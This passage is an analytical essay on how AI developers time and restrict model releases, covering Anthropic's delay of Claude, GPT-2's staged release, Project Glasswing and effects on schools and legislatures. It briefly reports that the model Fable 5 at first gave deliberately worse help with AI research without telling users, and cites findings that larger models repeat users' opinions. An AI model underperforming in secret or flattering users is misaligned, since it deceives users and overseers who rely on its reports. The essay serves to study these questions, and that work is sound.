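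Amodei said on the podcast that the world "probably gained a few months" and that Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. Perrigo thought the decision had likely cost the company billions of dollars. Both estimates assume that Claude would have caused a sensation. If Claude, released by a small company with few computers to spare, would have had only a modest reception, Anthropic lost less by waiting, but the delay also did less to prevent an earlier race.

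Even if Claude would have been a hit, there was a limit to what Anthropic could achieve alone. Suppose *n* developers could each launch a chatbot, on dates *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ. The race starts on the earliest of them:

race begins = min(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ)

The developer that could release first can delay the race by waiting, but only until another developer launches. For Anthropic, that happened on 30 November 2022, so waiting delayed the race by about three months according to Perrigo's dates and perhaps half a year according to the essay's. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected he had done the right thing, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

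Anthropic also kept quiet, although its restraint could influence rivals only if they knew about it. OpenAI's staff reportedly heard rumours that autumn of a chatbot from Anthropic. From such rumours they could have learned that Anthropic was able to launch, but not that it had decided against it. If the rumours did hurry OpenAI, Anthropic's secrecy may have helped bring about the launch it hoped to avoid. A public announcement would also have been risky, because every other company would have learned that a powerful chatbot was possible.

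Some of Anthropic's founders had wanted a more cautious company from the start. In the conversation Anthropic recorded, one said he had not been sure the world would benefit from another AI laboratory. He had long argued that the group should set up a non-profit and do only safety research. He changed his mind because he thought their constraints, including the need for capital, left them little choice.

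The founders now reject permanent restraint. One of them criticised the idea that it is virtuous to "nobly fail" by putting safety first so impractically that the company drops out of the competition. He called this self-defeating because it leaves the decisions to people who care less about safety. The founders hope instead for a "race to the top", in which a safe and successful company pushes the others to copy it. This is a serious objection to keeping models in the laboratory for years, and it comes from the company best known for having kept them there for months. But the founders own a large AI company, so one would expect them to argue this way.

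### What the time bought

Anthropic published a good deal of safety research between the summer of 2022 and Claude's release in March 2023. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., August 2022) released nearly 39,000 attempts by hired testers to make the company's models misbehave. The paper found that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other kinds tested did not. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., September 2022) used very small networks to study how a network can store more concepts than it has neurons, which is one reason its inner workings are so hard to read.

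Two more papers followed in December, after ChatGPT's launch. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues described a way to train a chatbot using a short list of written principles. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the principles, and then a model, rather than a person, judges which of two answers is less harmful. Amodei has cited this work as an example of Anthropic's contribution to safety. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, he said at one of its events that the method lets a company tell Congress which principles it trained its model on. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues had models write test questions for other models, and found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them.

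The founders were also working out rules for themselves. According to Anthropic's recording, the idea behind its Responsible Scaling Policy dates to late 2022, when one founder and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher from outside the company, discussed whether to stop making models larger until certain safety problems had been solved. They replaced the single stopping point with a series of thresholds, each requiring new tests and stronger safeguards. Anthropic adopted the policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar ones.

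Anthropic did work on safety during the delay, and anyone can read the results, but it is less clear that the delay made the work possible. The study of tiny networks did not depend on Claude, and Anthropic continued to publish safety research after it had put Claude on sale. Not launching mainly helped a company of fifty people concentrate on that work, because it did not also have to run a service for millions of users. That advantage is real but modest, and it would be smaller for a developer with a thousand employees.

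Three to six months did not come close to solving the problem either. In 2024 Amodei still described the dangers of AI systems as an empirical question that Anthropic existed to answer. If safety methods lag capability by years, a delay that ends when the next company launches cannot close the gap, so the case for delay requires a plan that binds every leading developer.

### Hassabis's slower plan

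In an interview with the journalist Cleo Abram, which Financial Express summarises, Demis Hassabis said he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer if he had had his way. He wanted the best scientists to collaborate on the last stages of building AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund jointly, working carefully and understanding each step before taking the next. He thought this might take a decade longer, or even two, and that the delay would be worth it "given the enormity of what we're dealing with".

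The public could still benefit while the general system stayed in the laboratory, because researchers could build narrow systems, each designed for a single scientific task. Hassabis's example is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. He imagined many such systems leading to cures for cancer, new materials or new sources of energy.

This only partly answers the complaint that secrecy would deprive people of everything AI can do, since a protein model will not help someone write a letter or learn a language. But a narrow system is much easier to judge, because its makers know what it is for and can check its predictions against experiments.

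Hassabis concedes a lot to defenders of early access. He said the public now gets AI perhaps only three to six months after the laboratories do, and that sampling it in small steps is probably better than "a shock to the system". He also said developers cannot fully understand their systems until millions of people have tested them, however good their in-house tests are.

The remark about testing is hard to reconcile with his original plan. If scientists need millions of users to understand a general-purpose system fully, they could not have understood every step inside a closed laboratory. He could reply that mass use mostly reveals a product's faults, such as the odd requests that make a chatbot answer badly, and that scientists can learn how a network works without that use. The two kinds of understanding overlap, but Anthropic's research on the inner workings of its models requires time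 and computers more than customers.

Hassabis's concession about gradual exposure raises the question of who would use the extra time. His plan would delay the arrival of dangerous systems, *D* in the earlier notation, by ten or twenty years. Safety researchers, who were already worried, would gain all of that time. But if the public pays attention only to systems it can use, *S* would move back by about as much as *D*, and the public would gain almost no time.

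Governments might be an exception, because they would have to pay for a new CERN and would want to know what they were paying for. But it is difficult to get them to start. In Anthropic's recording, the founders recall visiting the White House in 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous, and being told by officials that the government was now paying attention. One of them remarked that nobody would have expected such a meeting in 2018. The kind of collaboration Hassabis wanted would have needed that much official interest several years earlier, when the only evidence was in research papers and demonstrations.

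Hassabis also said that researchers had expected to need one to three more breakthroughs before machines could handle language and abstract concepts as well as they now do. Language turned out to be easier than they expected. If the people running a careful programme had assumed they had many years, they might have planned their safety work around the wrong schedule.

### Why Google held LaMDA back

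Google came closer than any other large company to keeping its best chatbot in the laboratory, partly for safety reasons. When it announced LaMDA in 2021, it warned that language models can absorb biases, imitate hateful speech and repeat misleading information, and said that reducing these risks was its highest priority. These faults can hurt users whichever company owns the model, so they are a reason for any developer to be cautious.

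Google also held back to protect its reputation. CNBC reported in December 2022 that employees had asked at a staff meeting whether ChatGPT was a missed opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, answered that the company had similar capabilities but had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose. People rely on Google's search engine for facts, and a chatbot that invents them would damage that trust. Google had already received bad publicity that June, when one of its engineers claimed that LaMDA was sentient.

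These two motives usually lead to the same decision, and an executive may not be able to separate them. They lead to different decisions when a rival launches, because a false answer harms a user as much as before, but Google has more to lose by not having a chatbot. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, and Bard still made things up. If the danger to users had been the main obstacle, the company would have had little reason to change its mind so quickly.

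Google also had a commercial reason to delay a launch, whether or not its executives said so. It earns most of its income from advertisements, many of them beside search results, and a chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to click on anything.

Hassabis also gives a less flattering explanation, reported by Financial Express. He says DeepMind had systems equivalent to ChatGPT at the time, but its researchers, who knew all the flaws, were too close to the systems to realise that people would find a chatbot useful even though it hallucinated (invented facts). On this account, DeepMind's apparent restraint was partly a failure to foresee the demand.

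Advocates of keeping models in the laboratory tend to overlook that staff who want a public release can leave and release a model elsewhere, as happened at Google. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2023 that two of the engineers behind Google's chatbot, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed for a public release. Executives refused, in at least one case because the program did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two left and founded Character.AI, which opened a chatbot to the public in September 2022.

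### Restraint as a costly signal

The most influential defence of Anthropic's delay came in October 2023 from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Its report *Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, examined how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI. Any company can claim to care about safety, so outsiders learn very little from the claim alone. The centre recommended paying attention to costly signals, which are statements or actions that will cause the sender political, reputational or financial harm if it fails to follow through. These signals help outsiders tell companies apart if a careless company would be unwilling to risk that harm.

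The report distinguishes four kinds of costly signal by when the sender pays.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public commitment | A public promise to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Building facilities for testing |
| Installment costs | In the future | Continuing checks on AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn the money back | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

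*Decoding Intentions* treats Anthropic's delay of Claude as an installment cost. Anthropic waited until another company had launched a similar product, accepting that it might lose future revenue, and this made its commitment to safety more believable. The report contrasts this with OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which described the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Researchers found the card useful, but it did less to persuade people of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the launch of ChatGPT a few months earlier had overshadowed it. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the report also criticised the "race to the bottom" on safety that ChatGPT may have triggered.

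One weakness of interpreting Claude's delayed release as a signal is that, in the summer of 2022, Anthropic had not told the public there was anything to delay. By the time it did, in March 2023, the race had started, so the delay could no longer reassure OpenAI or Google, although it could still improve Anthropic's reputation.

Withholding Claude did improve Anthropic's reputation. Perrigo writes that many people in AI safety trusted Amodei more than other executives because of it. By 2024 Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion, and its policy chief, Jack Clark, said the company's essential bet was to show that safer technology makes more money. *Decoding Intentions* says that winning a larger market share later was not Anthropic's reason for holding Claude back. Even so, a cost that a company partly recovers through its reputation looks more like a reducible cost than an installment.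 In 2026, when an interviewer told Amodei that people distrust executives who claim to be doing good, he still cited the delay and asked to be judged by what his company had done.

This makes the episode weaker evidence of self-sacrifice than it first appears. CSET itself warned that signals can be noisy, that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional. The delay could still have been sincere, since a company can do the right thing and benefit from it, and in 2022 Amodei could not have known that he would recover any of the cost.

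Altman objected to the report. Toner was a director of OpenAI when she co-wrote it, and Altman reprimanded her in an email, according to Futurism, which relied on the *New York Times*. He said that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer-protection regulator, was investigating the company over a data breach. The Decoder repeats a claim by Charles Duhigg of the *New Yorker* that Altman then set board members against one another to force Toner out. Duhigg cited one unnamed person familiar with the events.

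Altman had some grounds for complaint, because a director who publicly rates a competitor above her own company gives investigators something to quote. There is also reason to read the report's comparison with care, because Toner knew both companies' reputations from the inside and would soon vote to remove Altman. But his reaction suggests that the comparison hurt. If companies dislike looking reckless beside a cautious rival, restraint can put pressure on competitors, as long as people hear about it.

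### What outsiders can check

The main objection to a private delay is that the public learns nothing from it. While Anthropic kept Claude private, teachers did not rethink homework and legislators did not hold hearings. Perrigo credits ChatGPT with alerting regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years. Amodei testified to the Senate about those dangers in July 2023, and senators would probably have been less interested a year earlier.

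Outsiders also cannot tell how a company spends the time. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) proposes asking how hard it would be to send a given signal without doing the thing it stands for. A company could easily say afterwards that it had held back a powerful model for safety, even if the model was unfinished or the company lacked the computers to serve customers. Published research is harder to fake, which is why Anthropic's papers are better evidence than Amodei's recollections. But the papers don't show how many of Anthropic's staff spent those months making the next model more capable.

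Promises about the future are no easier to rely on. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), an American digital-rights group, argued that voluntary commitments are unstable because companies' incentives change. It cited Google, which promised in 2023 to publish reports on its significant new models and, according to the newsletter *Transformer*, did not keep that promise. CDT added that more capable models may earn more money, so any rule that delays them costs the company more. If so, Anthropic's restraint in 2022 came when it was easiest, before Claude had any customers. *What could be more topical on the EAF* recounts that critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI, accuse Anthropic of later abandoning an early assurance that it would release only "second-best" models.

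Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made a similar point to Perrigo about the companies' safety policies. He welcomed the policies but thought companies could easily put profit ahead of them, and he wanted governments to regulate to stop companies from setting their own thresholds.

A developer can reduce secrecy without releasing the model. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because the model was too good at cyberattacks, but it published a 244-page system card, as the University of Maryland notes. It could have published something similar about the first Claude in 2022. Legislators and journalists would then have had a description of a working chatbot about three months before ChatGPT appeared, although Anthropic's rivals would have had it too. And if the defenders of early access are right that people don't take a technology seriously until they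 have used it, few people would have read the document.

A system card also leaves readers dependent on the company that wrote it. Someone outside the company must be able to use a withheld model to check whether it is as dangerous as its developer says and whether the safety work has made any difference.

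## The case for an earlier, quieter release to selected users

Some critics of the ChatGPT launch also oppose secrecy. They want developers to show a new model first to selected outsiders: researchers who can test it, officials who may have to regulate it, teachers and others whose work it will disrupt, and security staff who can repair what it might break. Once these people have fixed what they can, the developer would let in a larger group, and finally the public.

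An earlier, quieter release lets selected users learn about a model before the public does. Pupils discovered ChatGPT at the same time as their teachers, and most schools had no policy ready. In the notation used earlier, early access gives the selected users a large *a*, because they start preparing months sooner, while *b* stays small as long as no popular product pushes rivals to move faster. The plan works only if these users can find the important problems and have time to deal with them before the public gets access.

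### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how a developer could give selected users access to a model. A model's weights are information that people can copy and study, but they are also a tool. Shevlane proposes that developers let people use the tool without giving them the information needed to rebuild it.

The developer then needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Some are part of the software, such as a filter on replies. Others are procedures, such as vetting applicants, limiting how many requests each user may send, watching for abuse and giving different users access to different abilities. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing those limits, for example by training the model further on harmful text.

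Publishing only part of a model is a poor substitute for releasing it to selected users. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT was often offensive, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate text with it unless they found replacement code online, which gave them full use of the model. Shevlane argues that this problem is general, because nobody can give out enough information for the good uses but too little for the bad ones.

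Shevlane does not count GPT-2's staged release as structured access. OpenAI released files it could no longer control, and the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks. ChatGPT fits his description better. OpenAI kept the weights and could ban users, but it no longer chose them or asked what they wanted the model for. This was a large change of policy. ChatGPT is an open-ended chatbot, and Shevlane notes that OpenAI had been keen to stop its GPT-3 customers from building those, although it would probably have accepted a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions.

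Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) orders the options from a model that nobody outside the developer can use to one that anyone can inspect in full.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read an announcement, if there is one | Everything | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Use a limited version first and a fuller one later | Whether to take the next step | GPT-2 |
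| Hosted | Type requests and read replies | The weights, the rules and who may log in | ChatGPT |
| API | Send requests from their own programs and sometimes adapt the model | The same, with better tracking of each customer | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run, study and alter the model | Parts it withholds, such as training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Inspect and rebuild the whole system | Almost nothing | BLOOM, built by more than 1,000 researchers |

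At several of these levels, the developer must also decide whether to admit everyone or only approved users. Lower levels in the table let outside researchers check a model more thoroughly but give the developer less power to prevent harm.

The number of people who have access to a model is therefore separate from how much each of them can examine. ChatGPT gave millions of people shallow access. Solaiman points out that a hosted model limits outside research, because users can do little beyond sending requests and reading replies. Selected researchers could see more. Shevlane suggests that researchers write programs to examine the model's inner workings, and that the developer run them and return the results. With that kind of access, even a group of fifty could study questions that ordinary ChatGPT users could not.

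### GPT-2's nine months

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-documented attempt to release a language model in steps. The company feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or fill social media with abuse. Solaiman and colleagues describe what OpenAI published and when.

| 2019 | Version released | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper describing the model |
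| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | A fuller report and a stronger detector |

OpenAI had four research partners. Cornell studied whether people believed the model's text, the Middlebury Institute studied its use by extremists, the University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how easily software could detect the output.

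Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain used GPT-2 to continue a *New York Times* article. When they picked out the most readable results, people found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66 per cent of the time. The two larger versions reached about 75 per cent, statistically similar to the real articles. In a second study, a program cleaned up the text without human selection, and 200 people rated each version. On a ten-point scale, average credibility was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the two larger versions was not statistically significant.

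That result mattered for OpenAI's next decision because, once the 774-million-parameter version was public, releasing the largest one would add little to anyone's ability to deceive. Kreps and McCain also found that readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away. Some suspected fake news, but none said that a machine had written the story.

Researchers at Middlebury trained copies of GPT-2 on jihadist, white-supremacist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writings. The copies soon produced text that mostly matched the intended ideology. An existing detector, GROVER, missed most of this text, but it almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated. So even if GROVER flagged only one or two per cent of an account's posts, investigators would have good reason to be suspicious.

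OpenAI's simple detector identified text from the smallest version with 88 per cent accuracy and text from the largest with 74 per cent, where guessing would score 50. A stronger detector reached about 95 per cent on the largest version. OpenAI published it with that version, so people could use it to spot the text from the day of release.

OpenAI also watched public forums for signs of misuse. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical skill, and the talk had declined by May. The company warned that it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

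The students who rebuilt GPT-2 made different choices. Connor Leahy, in Munich, planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Two students at Brown University published theirs that August, partly to show that they could. OpenAI's example and arguments may have influenced Leahy, but one other team was enough to make the withheld model's abilities available. OpenAI admitted that before announcing GPT-2 it had not known how quickly other laboratories would produce something similar, and that it could rarely find out how far the replications had got.

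The partnerships were also slow to arrange because each one required detailed legal negotiation. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting each partner once for access to several models. In 2022, this would have let OpenAI send a new chatbot to an approved group straight away.

### Was the caution excessive?

In 2025 OpenAI called its caution over GPT-2 "outsized" and blamed it on an outdated belief about AGI. Brundage, who had been closely involved in planning the release, disputed this. He said of the decision that "none of it" depended on that belief, as quoted in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He also said that OpenAI had shared what it learned at each step and that many security experts had thanked the company.

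The lack of visible misuse is consistent both with GPT-2 being harmless and with the delay having worked. The Brown copy is better evidence, because from August anyone could download a model much like the one OpenAI was withholding, yet by November the company had seen no significant move towards misuse. The last three months of the delay therefore probably prevented very little. But OpenAI had this evidence only because it had spent the year looking for misuse, and nobody had it in February.

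Some researchers complained instead in 2019 that the danger was exaggerated. A few suspected a publicity stunt, because OpenAI had demonstrated the model to selected news outlets while calling it too risky to publish. Whatever the motive, OpenAI had given selective access in a way that drew public attention to the model.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models often and changes little each time. He doubted that the changes between OpenAI's models would always be so small. If he is right, a trial with selected users matters most just before the release of a much more capable model.

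### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but, as Willison noted, gave it only to a very restricted set of partners. The access programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to give the software industry time to prepare for the model's skill at cyberattacks.

Anthropic's named launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of its models and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

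The partners found problems quickly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

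Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, most of them from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and judged 1,094 to be real and serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the code's maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14 per cent. A serious flaw took about two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

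Part of the explanation is that the programme was young. Maintainers conventionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and Anthropic expected many more patches to follow. Some patches had probably also gone uncounted. But selected access gave defenders a tool for finding flaws without giving volunteers more time to fix them, and the company acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system.

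Anthropic released the public version, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*), 63 days after the announcement. A maintainer who had received a vulnerability report on the day of the announcement would still have been within the usual 90-day disclosure period.

The head start was longer than a count of days suggests, though. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes safeguards that prevent ordinary programmers from using Fable 5 to hack infrastructure. Defenders keep an advantage until someone defeats those safeguards or another company releases a comparable model without them. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many rivals to have such models within six to twelve months.

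The same post makes the timing of the public release look odd. Anthropic wrote that a general release would need very strong safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It released Fable 5 one week later. Anthropic, which decided when the trial ended, may have nearly finished the safeguards and been overcautious in the post, or it may have settled for weaker safeguards than it had described.

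The first partners were mainly large technology companies. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* points out that power, water, healthcare and communications were absent. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some from those sectors. They had to meet its security requirements before starting, so they had at most a week with the model before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic did not identify them or their countries, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge the selection. It had offered the most advanced tools to about 200 organisations, but estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need them.

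Anthropic never gave out the weights, so it could still reverse the release. The company later announced that the US government had issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5.

### GPT-6 Astra's tiers

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and said in its launch post that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get it "over the coming days". The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, according to The Free Press Journal. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. OpenAI planned to widen access and relax the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

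Anthropic had made the public wait nine weeks for any version of its model. OpenAI released most of Astra to the public within days but gave no date for the dangerous part. This arrangement is closer to the tiers Shevlane proposed.

Tiers like these can protect defenders for longer than a fixed delay because they continue after the public gets access. But both companies designed their programmes around cyberattacks. A bank could use Mythos Preview for weeks before the public had anything like it, while neither programme gave schools a similar period to work out how the new model would affect coursework.

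### What schools could have done with six months

Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, argued in early 2023 that OpenAI seemed to have forgotten students and teachers when it released ChatGPT. Pupils were handing in its answers within weeks, and most teachers could not react as quickly as Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. The site had banned ChatGPT's answers by 5 December, five days after the release, because they were often wrong but looked right.

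OpenAI had reason to expect the problem. In 2019 Solaiman and colleagues had named education as a field that might need records of how a text was produced, because software would struggle to recognise machine writing from the words alone. Yet OpenAI did not say it was talking to American educators until two months after the launch, when it also published a detector. By OpenAI's own figures, the detector caught 26 per cent of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human ones.

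Those numbers would have made the detector dangerous in a classroom. Suppose a teacher collects 100 essays and ChatGPT wrote 20 of them. The detector flags about five of those 20 and about seven of the 80 that pupils wrote themselves, so most of the accused pupils are innocent. An accusation is more likely to be right than wrong only if ChatGPT wrote more than about a quarter of the essays. OpenAI measured the error rates on deliberately difficult texts, so they might differ for ordinary homework, but the company warned that the tool was "not fully reliable".

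Raicu thought OpenAI could have consulted teachers and students before the launch, or waited until it had a better way to identify AI-written text. Consultation is the better suggestion, because a good detector might never have arrived. If OpenAI had given a few dozen schools and some education researchers a chat version of GPT-3.5 in May 2022, they could have tried it on real assignments before November. They would have learned within weeks which homework it could do. They could also have tested the detector on their own pupils' writing and warned others not to rely on it.

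By the start of the autumn term, the pilot schools could have published examples of the model's mistakes, a draft policy and some assignments that still worked, such as writing essays in class or correcting a chatbot's answer. Raicu describes teachers improvising some of this after the launch. OpenAI could also have spent an afternoon revising its announcement so that the warning about ChatGPT's plausible but wrong answers appeared at the top instead of far down.

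Six months would not have been enough to rewrite national examinations or train every teacher. The pilot would also have helped other schools only if its results were public, and the pilot schools could not easily have published advice about a chatbot while keeping it secret. The realistic version of this policy is therefore a trial that is restricted to selected users but publicly known.

A limited release to schools would not have required a new kind of access. Developers could already use GPT-3 through the API in 2022, and OpenAI could have paid a few of them to build a classroom version, but it had no plan to involve schools.

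### What selected users miss

A small group tends to find the problems it looks for. OpenAI chose its GPT-2 partners to study propaganda, extremism, detection and bias, and its GPT-2 report lists no partner that tested how the model would affect homework. OpenAI later wrote that people often misused its API models in different ways from those it had feared most, and that it could not have learned this from research alone.

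The lesson came from API customers, whose applications OpenAI had reviewed for much of that time, although defenders of early public access cite such experience too. It shows that a developer needs real users with varied purposes, and a few thousand may be enough to correct its worst guesses. Some faults appear only with millions of users, so the trial would reduce the surprises at a public launch but not eliminate them.

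Selected partners may also be less willing to complain, because a partner that depends on Anthropic for early access has more to lose from a public quarrel than a blogger does. Fable 5 at first gave deliberately worse help with AI research without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!* reports that after public protests, Anthropic changed the model to refuse such requests or pass them to a weaker model, and to tell the user when it does.

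### Insiders, leaks and silence

Early access is valuable, and the developer decides who gets it. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all had Mythos Preview before any small competitor could use Fable 5. There are good reasons to start with companies whose software billions of people use, but this still favours firms that were already powerful.

Shevlane replies that wide access does not necessarily spread power, because many tools are most useful to people who already have authority or money. An employee, for example, cannot simply use the company's surveillance software to monitor the boss. He also distinguishes using a system from having a say in its rules, which ChatGPT's users did not have. He suggests that governments set the rules for access, or that an independent body run a shared service for many developers' models.

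These replies defend a system that did not exist in 2022 and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has built since. OpenAI picked the GPT-2 partners, and Anthropic chose who joined Glasswing, although it consulted the US government before expanding the programme. Solaiman observes that a developer that restricts access still makes decisions that concentrate power. Publishing the selection criteria and reserving places for schools, hospitals and critics would help, and a company could do both without waiting for a law.

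Leaks are a more practical difficulty. Before Stability AI published the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, it let people use the model on a hosted service. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days later. A service that never hands over the weights is safer, but users can still share passwords, show a friend their screen or talk to a journalist.

The risk grows quickly with the size of the group. If each partner independently has a chance *p* of leaking, the chance that none of *n* partners leaks is

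(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each partner has a one per cent chance of leaking within six months, four partners have a 96 per cent chance of keeping the secret, 50 partners have a 61 per cent chance and 200 have a 13 per cent chance. Real partners vary, so these figures are only an illustration, but a trial large enough to include many kinds of user will probably not stay secret for six months.

A quieter release is therefore harder to defend than an earlier one. Glasswing was restricted but publicized, and according to Anthropic it prompted broad discussions in the software industry and with governments. Most people in those discussions had never used the model. In 2022, publicizing a trial in schools would also have alerted Google and Anthropic, but a secret trial would have prepared only the schools that took part.

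## Whether the debate needed public access

Defenders of early public access believe that people began arguing about language models because they could use ChatGPT. If so, attention to AI should have jumped after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, and models the public could not try should have drawn much less attention. Attention did jump, but models closed to the public also made world news less than six months before the launch and again in 2026.

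### News coverage and searches

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected articles about AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, from the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. The sites' combined average rose from 132 articles a month to 842. A typical site went from one article every four days to three every two days. The abstract gives the increase as tenfold, but 842 is a little more than six times 132.

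Some of the increase may come from the researchers' use of Google Search to find the articles, because it may favour newer pages and so make the earlier months look quieter than they were. This is unlikely to explain a sixfold rise, especially as public searches jumped at the same time. Ryazanov and colleagues charted Google searches for "AI" and "ChatGPT" and wrote that interest reached levels several orders of magnitude above the previous year's. Google Trends data cannot really support that claim, because it scores interest from 0 to 100 instead of counting searches, and many people type "ChatGPT" only to open the website. The chart is therefore poor evidence of how much interest rose, though it is still good evidence of when.

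The new coverage went beyond ChatGPT. On most of the sites, between half and three-quarters of the later articles named it. Excluding those would still leave roughly 210 to 420 articles a month, more than the total before the launch.

Worry also became more common in the coverage. The share of articles with language about danger, warnings or crime rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Because there were also many more articles overall, the number with such language rose from about 50 a month to about 377. Two people read a sample of 400 sentences containing such language, half from each period. Both found that the share presenting AI itself as the danger had roughly doubled, from about a third to about two-thirds. Some of the new worries were specific, such as cheating in exams and convincing fraudulent emails, but references to unspecified dangers from AI also roughly doubled.

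Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, found calmer coverage in 24,827 articles about language models from 703 outlets. A program classified 66 per cent of them as neutral in tone and 28 per cent as positive. The findings are compatible because the program scored whole articles, while Ryazanov's two readers looked only at sentences that already mentioned some danger. About one in eight of the articles came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases.

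### Legislatures

Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, publishes an annual AI Index that tracks how often legislatures mention AI. Its *Policy and Governance* reports 1,247 mentions worldwide in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023, a rise of 74 per cent.

Legislators were already talking about AI more every year, however. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) found that mentions in 81 countries had grown nearly 6.5 times since 2016, which works out at about 37 per cent a year. If that growth had simply continued, the total for 2023 would have been about

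1,247 × 1.37 ≈ 1,700

The actual total was about 470 higher. By this estimate, about half of the year's increase continued the old trend and the rest was new. The estimate is rough because it assumes smooth growth and the same counting method in both editions.

The institute has since changed its method, so its later figures cannot be compared directly with the earlier ones. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counts each legislative session once, however many times speakers mention AI in it. That count rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, so interest was still growing in the second year after the launch.

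The change in the US Congress was much sharper. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 18 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The report describes the timing as consistent with generative AI reaching the mainstream in late 2022, but witness counts can show only that the timing matches.

Some governments were working on AI policy long before ChatGPT. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, countries published 24 national AI strategies in 2019, the peak year, and eight in 2023. But a ministry can write a strategy without many voters noticing, and ChatGPT may have given more politicians a reason to discuss AI in public.

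### American opinion

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, regularly asks adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The remaining respondents answered "equally" or did not answer. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the full series.

| Survey dates | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 18% |
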